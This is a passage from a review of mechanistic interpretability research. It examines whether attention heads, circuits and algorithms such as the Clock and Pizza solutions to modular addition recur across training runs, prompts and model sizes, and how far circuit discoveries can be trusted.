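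They also report that the residual stream is steadier than the heads, which is plausible because McCann found that a rotation could bring the residual streams of nine Pythia models fairly close together. However, they measured the residual stream with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between inputs in one network with those in the other and ignores rotations. A CKA of 0.9 is not directly comparable to an attention cosine of 0.7, because they are on different scales. Applying CKA to the heads' outputs too would make the comparison fairer.

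Finally, they silenced each head in turn and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. In later layers, the heads less likely to recur across training runs tended to matter more. But they describe the correlations as small and noisy, and in a layer with only 8 heads, a correlation must exceed about 0.7 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

### What a head does, when it forms and where it sits

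A best-match score combines several questions that can have different answers. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes comparing heads by their function, when they form in training, their position in the network, their connections to other components, and their location in weight space.

Trott applied this to previous-token heads, which attend from each token to the one before it, in nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes (14 million to 410 million parameters). At each of 16 checkpoints, Trott measured how much attention each head gave to the previous token and recorded the highest value in the model. This maximum rose sharply at around step 1,000 in every size, after about 2 billion tokens. Curves from different seeds of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99. The shared onset, between steps 512 and 2,000, is a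 more useful result than the correlation, because any two curves that rise once at roughly the same time will correlate strongly. Larger models started slightly earlier and reached higher values.

The heads' positions varied more. In the six-layer, 14-million-parameter model, the strongest previous-token heads were in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Unlike the results for timing, the results for position also depended on how Trott measured attention to the previous token. Trott looked only at attention, so the study doesn't establish that these heads have the same function in each model.

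Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found the same split with heads that help the smallest Pythia model tell which sense of a word is meant. In "marinated lamb", such a head attends from "lamb" to "marinated". In all nine seeds, this attention grew most between steps 1,000 and 2,000, but the strongest head was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and layer 4 in the rest. This evidence is only partly independent, because the informative word came directly before the ambiguous one, so a plain previous-token head would also score highly. In the main Pythia-14M model, one of the two best heads was largely a previous-token head. In "friendly sort of lamb", it attended to "of", while the other head still attended to "friendly". Silencing the two heads made the model noticeably worse at distinguishing senses, but Rivière and Trott ran that test only on the main model.

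### Induction heads from the same starting weights

Previous-token heads are also part of a circuit for continuing repeated text. After "a b c a b", an induction head attends from the second "b" to the "c" that followed the first one, and copies it as the prediction. It finds that "c" using a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which has marked "c" as preceded by "b".

Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, tested whether the starting weights determine where these heads form. They split a model with 127 million parameters and 144 heads into the vocabulary-related parts (the tokenizer, the embeddings and the output layer) and the rest, which they call the body. They trained the same body three times, each time with a different data order, tokenizer and starting embeddings. In one condition, the body was random. In the others, it came from a "donor" model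 already trained on English text, on English with every word replaced by its part of speech, or on Shuffle-Dyck, an artificial language of nested and crossing brackets.

The heads were identified by running each trained model on sequences of random tokens in which every sequence appeared twice. A head counted as an induction head if, on average, it gave more than 30% of its attention to the token that an ideal induction head would pick. The threshold for previous-token heads was 50%. Comparing heads by index makes sense here because all three runs started with the same body.

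| Starting body | Type of head | Heads found in all three runs | Heads found in any run | Mean Jaccard index | Correlation of head scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Previous-token | 0 | 10 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Random | Induction | 0 | 12 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Shuffle-Dyck | Previous-token | 1 | 8 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Shuffle-Dyck | Induction | 0 | 19 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Parts of speech | Previous-token | 3 | 6 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
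| Parts of speech | Induction | 4 | 5 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| English | Previous-token | 2 | 6 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| English | Induction | 3 | 4 | 0.83 | 0.97 |

Every run that started from a random body formed induction heads, but no two runs had one in the same position. If each run's roughly four induction heads were placed at random among the 144 positions, there would be no overlap about 70% of the time, so this result is as expected if the starting weights had no influence. Three runs are too few to rule out a weak influence. The comparison also counts only exact head matches, so the heads may still have tended to form in the same layers.

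The English and part-of-speech donors had already formed induction heads, and the later runs kept them in nearly the same places. The Shuffle-Dyck donor had formed none, and the induction heads in runs that started from it were as scattered as those in runs that started from a random body. Further training tends to reuse an induction circuit once it exists. Fittschen and colleagues confirmed this by writing an induction circuit into a random model by hand and then training the model, which kept its induction heads in those positions.

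An earlier study of a toy model helps explain why heads' positions vary so much between training runs. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer to label images by copying the label of a matching example. They then repeated the training with only one of the eight second-layer heads active at a time. Each head could learn the task alone, and the one that learned it fastest was also the one that became strongest when all eight trained together. Small initial advantages therefore seem to determine which head learns the task first.

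Changing only the order of the data made little difference in the toy model, whereas Fittschen and colleagues found scattered heads. These results may not conflict, because their runs also changed the tokenizer and the embeddings, and either change could have given a different head the early advantage. An experiment that varied data order, tokenizer and embeddings one at a time would show which of them scatter the heads.

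In Fittschen and colleagues' models, induction heads formed after 15 to 30 million words, or roughly 20 to 40 million tokens, about a hundredth of the 2 billion tokens that Pythia needed for its previous-token heads. However, Pythia's batches are 128 times larger. In training steps, their induction heads formed between about step 1,300 and step 2,600, close to the range for Pythia. The match may be a coincidence, since the learning rates and architectures also differ, but the comparison shows that the 2-billion-token figure is specific to Pythia's training recipe.

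### Released sets of seeds and outlier runs

Studies like these require many training runs of the same model. The Pythia seeds come from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which added nine training runs to the original one for each of five model sizes. The paper compares its release with three earlier sets of runs.

| Set | Models | Runs | Checkpoints during training |
|---|---|---|---|
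| MultiBERTs | BERT-base | 25 | 28, for five of the runs |
| GPT-2 (Karamcheti and colleagues, 2021) | 124 and 355 million parameters | 5 of each size | 600 per run |
| Llama-2-7B (Madaan and colleagues, 2024) | 7 billion parameters | 10 | 21 per run, not public |
| PolyPythias | 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters | 10 of each size | 154 per run |

Gurnee and colleagues used the GPT-2 set, and Bali and colleagues have since released the weights of all their models. The public decoder-only models among these have at most 410 million parameters, so it is uncertain how well the results apply to the much larger models people use.

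In PolyPythias, the seed changes both the starting weights and the training batches. Van der Wal and colleagues trained linear probes for seven kinds of linguistic information, such as parts of speech and sentiment, and found that the probes' accuracy developed similarly in every seed. This supports the claim that every seed represents this information somewhere. They draw the stronger conclusion that the representations remain similar across seeds, but they measure only how much a probe can extract from each model and how far a model's representation moves between checkpoints. They don't compare the directions in one seed with those in another.

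The models also differed in their answers to multiple-choice questions. Agreement with the original seed settled at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With four equally common answers, a kappa of 0.5 means two models give the same answer 62.5% of the time.

Two of the 50 runs, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model, had sudden spikes in training loss. They were the only runs whose final accuracy on any of four tasks was more than two standard deviations from the mean for their model size. Van der Wal and colleagues also summarised each checkpoint by statistics of its weights, such as their size, and fitted a model that sorts the checkpoints into five stages. Normal runs passed through the stages in order, while these two skipped a stage and later returned to earlier ones. They began to deviate from the normal order long before their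 accuracy dropped. However, a run's stages did not reliably predict its final accuracy until at least step 120,000 of 143,000.

Trott's nine seeds of this model include both outliers, seeds 3 and 4. An unusual or missing head in either seed could result from failed training rather than ordinary variation, so studies that use these two seeds should report results with and without them.

### Which claims carry over to a new run

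There is good evidence that language models, at least small ones, form previous-token heads and induction heads. The training step at which they form agrees to within about a factor of two across the Pythia seeds, but this result shouldn't be extended to a different training recipe without a new test. The evidence about which layer they form in is weaker, though a range such as "layer 3 or 4 of this six-layer model" might hold. There is no support for expecting a particular numbered head to do the job in a model trained from scratch, so anyone studying a new run should search for the head again. In Fittschen and colleagues' experiment, finding the induction heads took only 16 repeated sequences of random tokens.

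A head's number is more useful for finding it in another model when the two models share a training history. In that experiment, induction heads stayed at the same positions even after the model got a new tokenizer and embeddings. Ordinary fine-tuning changes a model less, so it will probably leave most induction heads in place. Researchers who find one in a released model can reasonably look for it first at the same position in the model's fine-tuned versions.

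## Several circuits for one behaviour in one trained network

Retraining a model moves its induction heads, but a single trained network has fixed weights, and researchers can measure anything inside it, so one might expect each of its behaviours to have one right explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues tested this on networks small enough to search almost exhaustively.

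### A network that computes XOR

XOR takes two bits and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then looked for explanations in two ways.

One way is to find a circuit first and interpret it afterwards. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and measured its circuit error, the share of inputs on which it disagrees with the full network. Eighty-five circuits had an error of zero. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, but one neuron often allows several readings. For example, a neuron's activation might be near 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many of two bits are on. The neuron is an OR gate if we count every activation above 0.5 as "on", and an AND gate if we count only those above 1.5. A set of readings is consistent if each gate gives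 the right value when applied to the values assigned to the neurons that feed it. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent sets of readings each, or 45,543 in total.

The other way is to start from an algorithm and look for it in the network. For example, XOR can be computed as "at least one bit is on, but not both", or as "the first bit without the second, or the second without the first". To test whether a neuron holds the value of "at least one bit is on", researchers use an interchange intervention. They run the network on (1, 0), record the neuron's activation and write it into a run on (0, 0). In the algorithm, this makes "at least one" true while "both" stays false, so the output should change from 0 to 1. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Méloux and colleagues tested just two algorithms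 and found 159 mappings of their variables onto neurons that scored perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

The 85 circuits don't have to be minimal, so some may be the same circuit with a few harmless connections added. The mappings are stronger evidence that several explanations can fit one network. Two algorithms with different intermediate steps both passed a causal test perfectly in the same weights, so passing that test can't show which one the network runs.

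The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. A language model has far more components than these networks, but it also performs far more tasks, so the toy results don't predict whether its explanations would be more or less unique. XOR also has only four inputs (apart from noise), which leaves little evidence to rule out a wrong explanation.

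Méloux and colleagues also studied a somewhat larger network, which distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They searched only its last few layers, which have three neurons each, and found 3,209 circuits that worked. Combining any of these with all the earlier layers gives a working circuit for the full network, so the full network has at least 3,209 circuits, though they may not be sparse.

### Redundant components

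Redundancy is one reason several circuits can work. Suppose two attention heads each add 1 to the score of the right answer, and the network gives that answer if the score is at least 1. An algorithm that prunes components one at a time can remove the first head without changing the answer. The second head is then essential, so it stays. If the algorithm tests the heads in the opposite order, it keeps the first head instead. The two circuits have no head in common, and both reproduce the answer. Someone who removed either head alone from the full network would see no change in the answer and might conclude that the head does nothing.

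Real models have this kind of redundancy. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) cite two examples in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. Kevin Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small that take over when researchers remove the main ones. McGrath and colleagues found that other heads contribute more after an important head is removed, which they called the Hydra effect. A backup head that becomes active only after another head is removed makes ablation even harder to interpret, because the altered network no longer works as the intact one did.

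### Subsets of a neuron group

Many interpretability demonstrations change a model's answer by intervening on a group of neurons. For example, the interpretability company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B, and the model then answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba" instead of "Scar". Removing 18 random neurons had little effect. The comparison shows that the group matters, but not that the model needs all 18 neurons or that no other group would have the same effect.

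Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, examined this in smaller models with two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character?"). An answer flips if the model then prefers Simba, the intermediate answer, to Scar, the final one. Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test every subset.

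| Model | Questions tested | Flipped by all 12 neurons | Flipped by each of two subsets with no shared neuron | Smallest subset that flips the *Lion King* answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 3 | 4 neurons |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 7 | 8 neurons |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 7 | 7 neurons |

Random groups of 12 never flipped an answer, so the effect depended on which group was selected. But in 17 of the 28 questions where the selected group flipped the answer, two separate parts of the group could each flip it alone.

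These alternatives were more common when the model's logit margin in favour of the right answer was small. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions with an original margin below 4 logits, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz calls this finding exploratory because the cut-off of 4 came from looking at the Qwen results. Part of the pattern follows from arithmetic. The neurons' effects were roughly additive, so two separate subsets can each overcome the margin only if the whole group's effect is at least about twice the margin. A small margin makes this condition easier to meet, even if the model's mechanism is no more redundant. The search also covered only the 12 selected neurons, so the answers with larger margins could have alternatives elsewhere in the model.

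A group of neurons can pass the usual tests without carrying the information it appears to carry. In a separate experiment on Qwen3-0.6B, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the margin on questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals hardly changed the margin, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The model relied on a steady signal that did not depend on the city. In the two-step experiment, activations from an unrelated question lowered the margin by 85% to 92%, so much of the effect there was probably disruption too. Neurons that can disrupt or redirect an answer also do not necessarily form a circuit that can produce it.

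### Different circuits, one mechanism

Makou and colleagues argue that circuits can look different and still be versions of one mechanism. They tested five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a copying task. Each prompt has five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model should predict the target. The words came from one of four frequency bands or from a mixed control. To find the circuits, they used ACDC, an algorithm that goes through a network's connections one at a time. It replaces the activation each connection carries with the activation from a corrupted prompt, and discards the connection if the output hardly changes. They ran it on three samples of prompts for each model and word condition, which produced 75 circuits.

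Circuits from different samples of the same word-frequency band had an average Jaccard index of 0.795 in the smallest model and 0.385 in the largest. The index was only 0.013 to 0.032 lower for circuits from different bands. Most of the variation therefore came from repeating the search rather than from word frequency.

Some connections appeared in the circuits for only one band. Adding them to the connections shared by all conditions helped with the other bands 81% to 97% as much as with their own. If the connections found only with rare words were specialised for rare words, they should have helped mainly with rare words. Only 1% to 2% of the band-specific connections were stable across samples. The same tests can detect real specialisation, since they found a difference in small transformers that Makou and colleagues had trained to use separate components for two rules.

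Removing any of the 75 circuits from its model reduced accuracy to almost zero, so none of these models had a second, completely separate circuit that could take over the task. With the two redundant heads, by contrast, removing one leaves the other to do the task.

But the circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, while circuits found with more common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to size, because the circuits for common words were smaller. That is plausible, since the asymmetry did not appear in a subject–verb agreement task where the circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger. I would describe the circuits as samples of one mechanism, some more complete than others, rather than as equivalent explanations.

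Makou and colleagues also found that a common way of testing circuits hides these differences. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of any component that has at least one selected connection. Testing this way raised the apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. A published list of connections may therefore score well because of connections that aren't on the list.

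### Noise in the importance scores

Many search methods score every connection on each prompt, average the scores and keep the connections with the highest averages. Suppose a circuit has room for only one of two connections. Their true average scores are 1.00 and 0.95, and each connection's score varies between prompts with a standard deviation equal to its mean. If the scores are independent, a search with 100 prompts will pick the weaker connection about 36% of the time. With 10,000 prompts, it will almost never do so.

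The approximate scores in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* often varied at least this much, which helps explain why resampling the prompts produced different circuits. Unlike the 85 circuits in the XOR network, which all reproduced the behaviour perfectly, these circuits disagreed with the full model on 44% of inputs on average. Some of the differences between them are therefore differences between poor explanations.

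Changing the search settings can produce different circuits with nearly the same error. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two settings gave circuits of 10 and 28 connections for a task that requires naming a later year than the one in the prompt. The circuits shared only three connections, but their errors were 0.20 and 0.19. On another task, two settings gave circuits that shared a single connection, but both circuits disagreed with the model on at least 69% of inputs, so that comparison is much weaker evidence that good alternatives exist.

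Wu and colleagues reduce the noise with a new scoring method, CEAP. The established method, EAP-IG, moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in small steps and, at each step, computes the gradient of the output with respect to a connection's activation. It then multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the activation. CEAP instead multiplies each step's gradient by the change in the activation during that step, and adds up the products.

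Suppose a connection carries a value $y$ and contributes $y^2$ to the output. If $y$ rises steadily from 0 to 1 during the first half of the steps and then stays at 1, the contribution grows by 1. The gradient, $2y$, averages 1 over the first half and equals 2 over the second, so EAP-IG gives the connection a score of 1.5. CEAP gives it the correct score of 1. EAP-IG would therefore wrongly rank this connection above one that contributes $1.2y$.

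Wu and colleagues tested CEAP on three tasks and four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, drawing four samples of 1,000 prompts for each task. CEAP's circuits from different samples overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more, and were about as faithful. More precise scores make repeated searches more likely to return the same circuit, but that doesn't mean no other circuit works.

### Different templates

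Estimating circuits more accurately doesn't make them agree across prompt templates. Besides the almost separate groups of circuits in GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues found that circuits also depended on the template in Pythia-160M. In one example, they patched a circuit that promoted plural verbs on one prompt, and it promoted singular verbs on another. They conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, since people can phrase the task in countless ways.

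Training models with mostly zero weights didn't clearly solve the problem. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in sparser models, but so did circuits for different tasks. The sparser models may therefore have been reusing the same components for more purposes rather than handling every template the same way.

Wu and colleagues infer different mechanisms mostly from low overlap between circuits, which Makou and colleagues show can be misleading. Running each template's circuit on the other templates' prompts would be a better test. Still, a change of template is more likely than a change in word frequency to require a different procedure, because it can move the relevant words. Makou and colleagues also cite a study by Franco and colleagues in which one attention head kept its general role across templates but carried different signals. If this is typical, a claim about what a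 head does could hold for every template while a claim about how it does it would not.

### Defensible choices by different analysts

Two analysts studying the same model and task can also make different reasonable choices about method. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured the effect of such choices in GPT-2 small. The task, indirect object identification, was to complete a sentence such as "Ann and Bob went to the park, and Bob gave a ball to" with "Ann". Mahale combined published options for seven choices, including the scoring method, the way of disabling components and the measure of success. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit.

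A fixed program then turned each circuit into the kind of statement a company might file under the EU's AI Act, listing the most important layers and the number of components involved. Pairs of combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, from 41% of the circuits, attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the second most common, from 28%, attributed it to late layers.

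Much of this disagreement comes from differences in the circuits' sizes. A third of them had 10 connections and more than a quarter had 10,000. The median overlap between two circuits was only 4%, but in nearly half of all pairs, one circuit was at least 25 times as large as the other. Those pairs couldn't have overlapped by more than 4% even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one.

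Among discovered circuits of the same size, the statements differed about 27% of the time, compared with 42% for random circuits of matching sizes, so the discovered circuits contain real information. Their advantage came from circuits with 200 connections or fewer. Between 500 and 2,000 connections, the random circuits gave more consistent statements, but only because a large random circuit touches nearly every component and so almost always produces the same statement.

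Mahale argues that the circuits are not one mechanism in different forms, because they succeeded on different prompts. Agreement on which prompts they got right was barely above chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015. I don't think this refutes Makou and colleagues. The smallest circuits were right on only about half the prompts, so many of them had not captured a working mechanism. The largest were right on about 95%, and two good copies of one mechanism could easily make different rare errors.

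The measure of success was the most influential choice, but fixing it still left the statements differing 59% of the time. Fixing the random sample of prompts made almost no difference. These numbers come from one model, one task and one software library. Mahale planned a replication on Pythia-160M but had not yet run it.

### Certified circuits

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) try to guarantee that a circuit won't change when someone edits the set of examples used to find it. Their method deletes a random part of the set, searches for a circuit in the usual way, and repeats this 1,000 times. With their main settings for images, each run deletes about 60% of the examples. A component enters the circuit if the evidence shows it would be selected in more than 95% of such runs. If neither selection nor exclusion reaches that level, the method abstains and leaves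 the component out.

Suppose someone then replaces one image. Only the 40% of runs that kept the image can change, so a component selected in more than 95% of runs before will still be selected in more than 55%. Anani and colleagues state a stronger guarantee, that the certified circuit stays the same. But the component could keep its majority and still fall below 95%, and the method could then abstain on it, which would change the circuit.

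They also ran the procedure from 40 seeds for each of 100 image classes, and the resulting circuits had a mean Jaccard index of 0.973. For each class, the runs used the same trained network, images, search algorithm and settings, and differed only in the random deletions. With 1,000 deletions in each run, most of that randomness averages out, so high agreement is unsurprising. The figure is not evidence that the circuits would recur with new images, another search algorithm or a retrained network.

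On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, certified circuits were 95% accurate, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits and 78% for the full network. A faithful circuit would reproduce the network's mistakes too, so this higher accuracy doesn't make certified circuits more faithful. Anani and colleagues also tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that output "crocodile" for every image would score 100% on crocodiles.

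### Choosing among explanations that fit

One response is to accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. Méloux and colleagues, in their study of small networks, compare this with Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which use different descriptions but make the same predictions. The approach works well for someone who wants to change a behaviour and can test the change on the inputs that matter. It works much less well for predicting what the network will do on untested inputs. As the example with singular and plural verbs shows, two circuits can give the same predictions on every test prompt but different ones on a new template.

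Another response is to set stricter standards. The simplest is to choose the smallest circuit, but Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra component is a good reason to reject an explanation. In the example of the two redundant heads, this standard wouldn't produce a unique answer, because each head alone is an equally small circuit. Requiring that the behaviour fail when the circuit is removed works better, because it rejects both one-head circuits and leaves only the circuit with both heads. Méloux and colleagues also suggest borrowing from the theory of causal abstraction, which requires an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to justify leaving any component out. Standards like these would rule out many of the explanations in this section, but nobody has shown that they leave only one in a language model.

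Researchers can also report the whole set of circuits that fit. Méloux and colleagues, who study circuit discovery as estimation, propose treating its result as a distribution over circuits. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if circuits from at least 100 resamples have an average Jaccard index above 0.8, which means that two circuits of equal size share about 89% of their connections. Mahale similarly proposes that a statement should hold in at least 80% to 95% of defensible analyses. The most common statement about GPT-2 small fell short of this threshold, holding in 41% of analyses.

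Redundancy can make essential components look optional if a report records only how often each one appears. If a search keeps one of two redundant heads at random, each appears in about half the circuits, and a list of components found in at least 95% of them contains neither. Similarly, in the copying task, the connections found in all five conditions recovered only 14% to 71% of the circuits' accuracy, while those found in most conditions recovered at least 99% in every model but the smallest. A useful report would therefore also record which components can replace each other.

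Reporting the set of circuits also shows which broader claims they all support. In the copying task, 85% to 100% of the known mechanism, in which previous-token heads feed induction heads, was common to every condition. It is therefore much safer to claim that the model copies with induction heads than to claim that it uses any particular list of connections.

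## Algorithms and circuits across training runs and model sizes

Two networks might solve a task by the same steps even if none of their heads or neurons match. To test whether separately trained networks do this, researchers started with tasks simple enough that they could write out the whole algorithm.

### One family of algorithms for group composition

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to combine the elements of a group. In their main example, each element is a way of rearranging five objects. The network receives two of the 120 rearrangements, $a$ and $b$, and must output the single rearrangement $ab$ that has the same effect as doing both.

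They proposed that the networks use what mathematicians call representations. A representation $\rho$ assigns a matrix to every element so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements, $\rho(a)\rho(b)=\rho(ab)$. The network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them, and gives each possible answer $c$ the score

$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big),$$

where $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries and $c^{-1}$ undoes $c$. The score is highest when $c=ab$, because the product is then the identity matrix.

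The main network used two representations. The sign representation is a single number, 1 if the rearrangement takes an even number of swaps and −1 if odd, so alone it rules out only half of the answers. The standard representation uses 4×4 matrices, and its score is the number of objects that $c$ and $ab$ put in the same place, minus one. The right answer scores 4, and an answer with two objects swapped scores 2. Of the network's 128 neurons, 119 were used for the standard representation, 7 were used for the sign representation, and 2 never fired. When Chughtai and colleagues kept only the part of the output scores that these two representations predict, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest was apparently noise.

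They then trained MLPs and transformers on seven groups, with four seeds each, and concluded that every network used this algorithm. But across 50 seeds of the five-object task, the networks differed in which representations they learned and how many. Two was the most common number, usually the sign and the standard, but some networks learned more. The results therefore show weak universality but not strong universality, since someone who had studied one seed would know how another network combines rearrangements but not which matrices it uses.

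Even the weak claim is in dispute. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Stander and colleagues, who studied networks trained on rearrangements under the same conditions and concluded that the networks use cosets instead. A coset here is a set of rearrangements with something in common, such as all those that put the first object third. The output scores can't easily settle the dispute, because checking the objects one at a time gives the same count of matching places as the standard representation. Finding the matrices in the activations doesn't settle it either, because each matrix entry is a weighted sum of such checks, up to a constant.

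### The Clock and the Pizza

The most studied group task is modular addition, in which the network must return the remainder of $a+b$ after division by $n$. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59 and found two algorithms. Both start by placing the numbers around a circle, with $a$ at the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/59$ and the whole number $k$ is the circle's frequency. A network usually has several circles with different frequencies.

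The Clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had found earlier, adds the two angles. This requires multiplying values from the two inputs, since $\cos(wa+wb)=\cos wa\cos wb-\sin wa\sin wb$, and attention can do that. The score for answer $c$ is

$$\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. Their midpoint is

$$\cos\!\Big(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big)\Big(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big),$$

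so its direction gives half the angle of the sum, or the opposite of that direction. On a 12-hour clock, 2 and 4 average to a point towards 3 o'clock, and 8 and 10 average to a point towards 9 o'clock, though both pairs add up to 6. Doubling the angle removes this ambiguity. ReLU neurons can do it approximately, because $|\cos t|-|\sin t|\approx\cos 2t$ and $|z|=\mathrm{ReLU}(z)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$. The score becomes

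$$\Big|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

The extra factor is a weakness because numbers on opposite sides of the circle average to its centre. On a 12-hour clock, the pairs (12, 6) and (1, 7) therefore look the same, even though they add up to 6 and 8. Modulo 59 no pair is exactly opposite, but with $k=1$, the score for two numbers 29 apart is only 3% as large as the score for two equal numbers. With $k=2$, the same two numbers are almost at the same point, so a second circle can make up for the first. In one Pizza network, accuracy was 32.8% with a single circle and 91.4% with three.

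Zhong and colleagues compared a transformer with ordinary attention to one with constant, equal attention to both inputs. In a Pizza network, a small change to either input's vector should affect the scores in the same way. The gradients for the two inputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 in the constant-attention network, compared with 0.33 in the ordinary one. When they isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores, and the Clock formula explained 75%. As they raised the strength of attention from none to full, networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched at higher strengths. Some networks may have used both at once, on different circles.

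These two algorithms may cover only a minority of networks. Among transformers that added perfectly, 34% of those with one layer passed a strict test of whether the numbers lay on circles, as did only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The test may have missed some networks that use circles, though, because it relies on principal components, which can blend two circles of similar strength.

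### Whether they are one algorithm

McCracken and colleagues describe Clock and Pizza as versions of a single scheme, in which each neuron in the first hidden layer receives a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$ of the same frequency. Each neuron therefore fires when the answer is likely to be in a certain set of numbers. Neurons with other frequencies pick out other sets, and the answer is the number where the sets overlap. This is similar to the Chinese remainder theorem, by which 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13. A prime such as 59 has no useful exact sets of this kind, so McCracken and colleagues define "approximate cosets", which are runs of neighbouring numbers on a neuron's circle.

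The evidence for the waves is good. In MLPs with up to four layers, McCracken and colleagues replaced the neurons' inputs with fitted waves and kept perfect accuracy under many training settings. The claim about approximate cosets is weaker because it is partly true by definition. Any neuron that responds to a single wave is positive on a run of neighbouring numbers, and any such run counts as an approximate coset. A network with wave-like neurons would therefore fit the description whether it used the Clock, the Pizza or something else.

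In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the more testable claim that networks don't learn the Clock in practice. They grouped neurons by frequency and looked at the values these neurons receive just after attention. In a true Clock these values should form a circle, but in a Clock network published by Zhong and colleagues they formed a filled disc, as in a Pizza network. Hundreds of other networks gave very similar results with and without ordinary attention.

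This conflicts with part of the earlier account but doesn't show that the two kinds of network are identical. Two networks can have the same hidden values for every pair of numbers but respond differently to small changes in the input vectors, so the difference in gradients can still be real.

A third design, which joins the two input vectors end to end instead of adding them, produced a torus, a surface with a separate circle for each input. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count the torus and the disc as one family, because adding the two circles turns the torus into the disc. But the addition sends every opposite pair to the centre, losing the information that distinguishes those pairs on the torus. The two shapes are therefore different solutions for the purpose of predicting which sums will be difficult for a network.

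Whether networks with and without ordinary attention use the same algorithm therefore depends on how much detail the description includes.

| Description | Networks with ordinary and constant attention | Source |
|---|---|---|
| They return the right remainder | Same | Zhong and colleagues |
| They combine waves of several frequencies | Same | McCracken and colleagues |
| Their first hidden layer receives a disc | Same in nearly all cases | Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues |
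| Their scores respond equally to both inputs | Different | Zhong and colleagues |
| They use particular frequencies | Can differ even between seeds | Chughtai and colleagues |

Researchers who claim that networks share an algorithm should therefore specify at what level, and what finding would count against the claim. McCracken and colleagues place their scheme at the most abstract of neuroscientist David Marr's levels, which concerns the problem a system solves rather than how it solves it. Agreement at that level is enough to predict that a new network will use several frequencies, but not what errors it will make.

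### Language models of different sizes

The most detailed evidence about model size in language models comes from *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024). They tested Pythia models on four tasks at checkpoints spanning 300 billion tokens of training. One task was indirect object identification, in which a prompt mentions John and Mary and stops just before naming the person John gave something to. The correct answer is "Mary". The others were choosing a pronoun that fits a name, naming a later year than the one in the prompt, and making a verb agree with its subject. They measured performance in models with up to 12 billion parameters and searched for circuits in those with up to 2.8 billion. At each checkpoint, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

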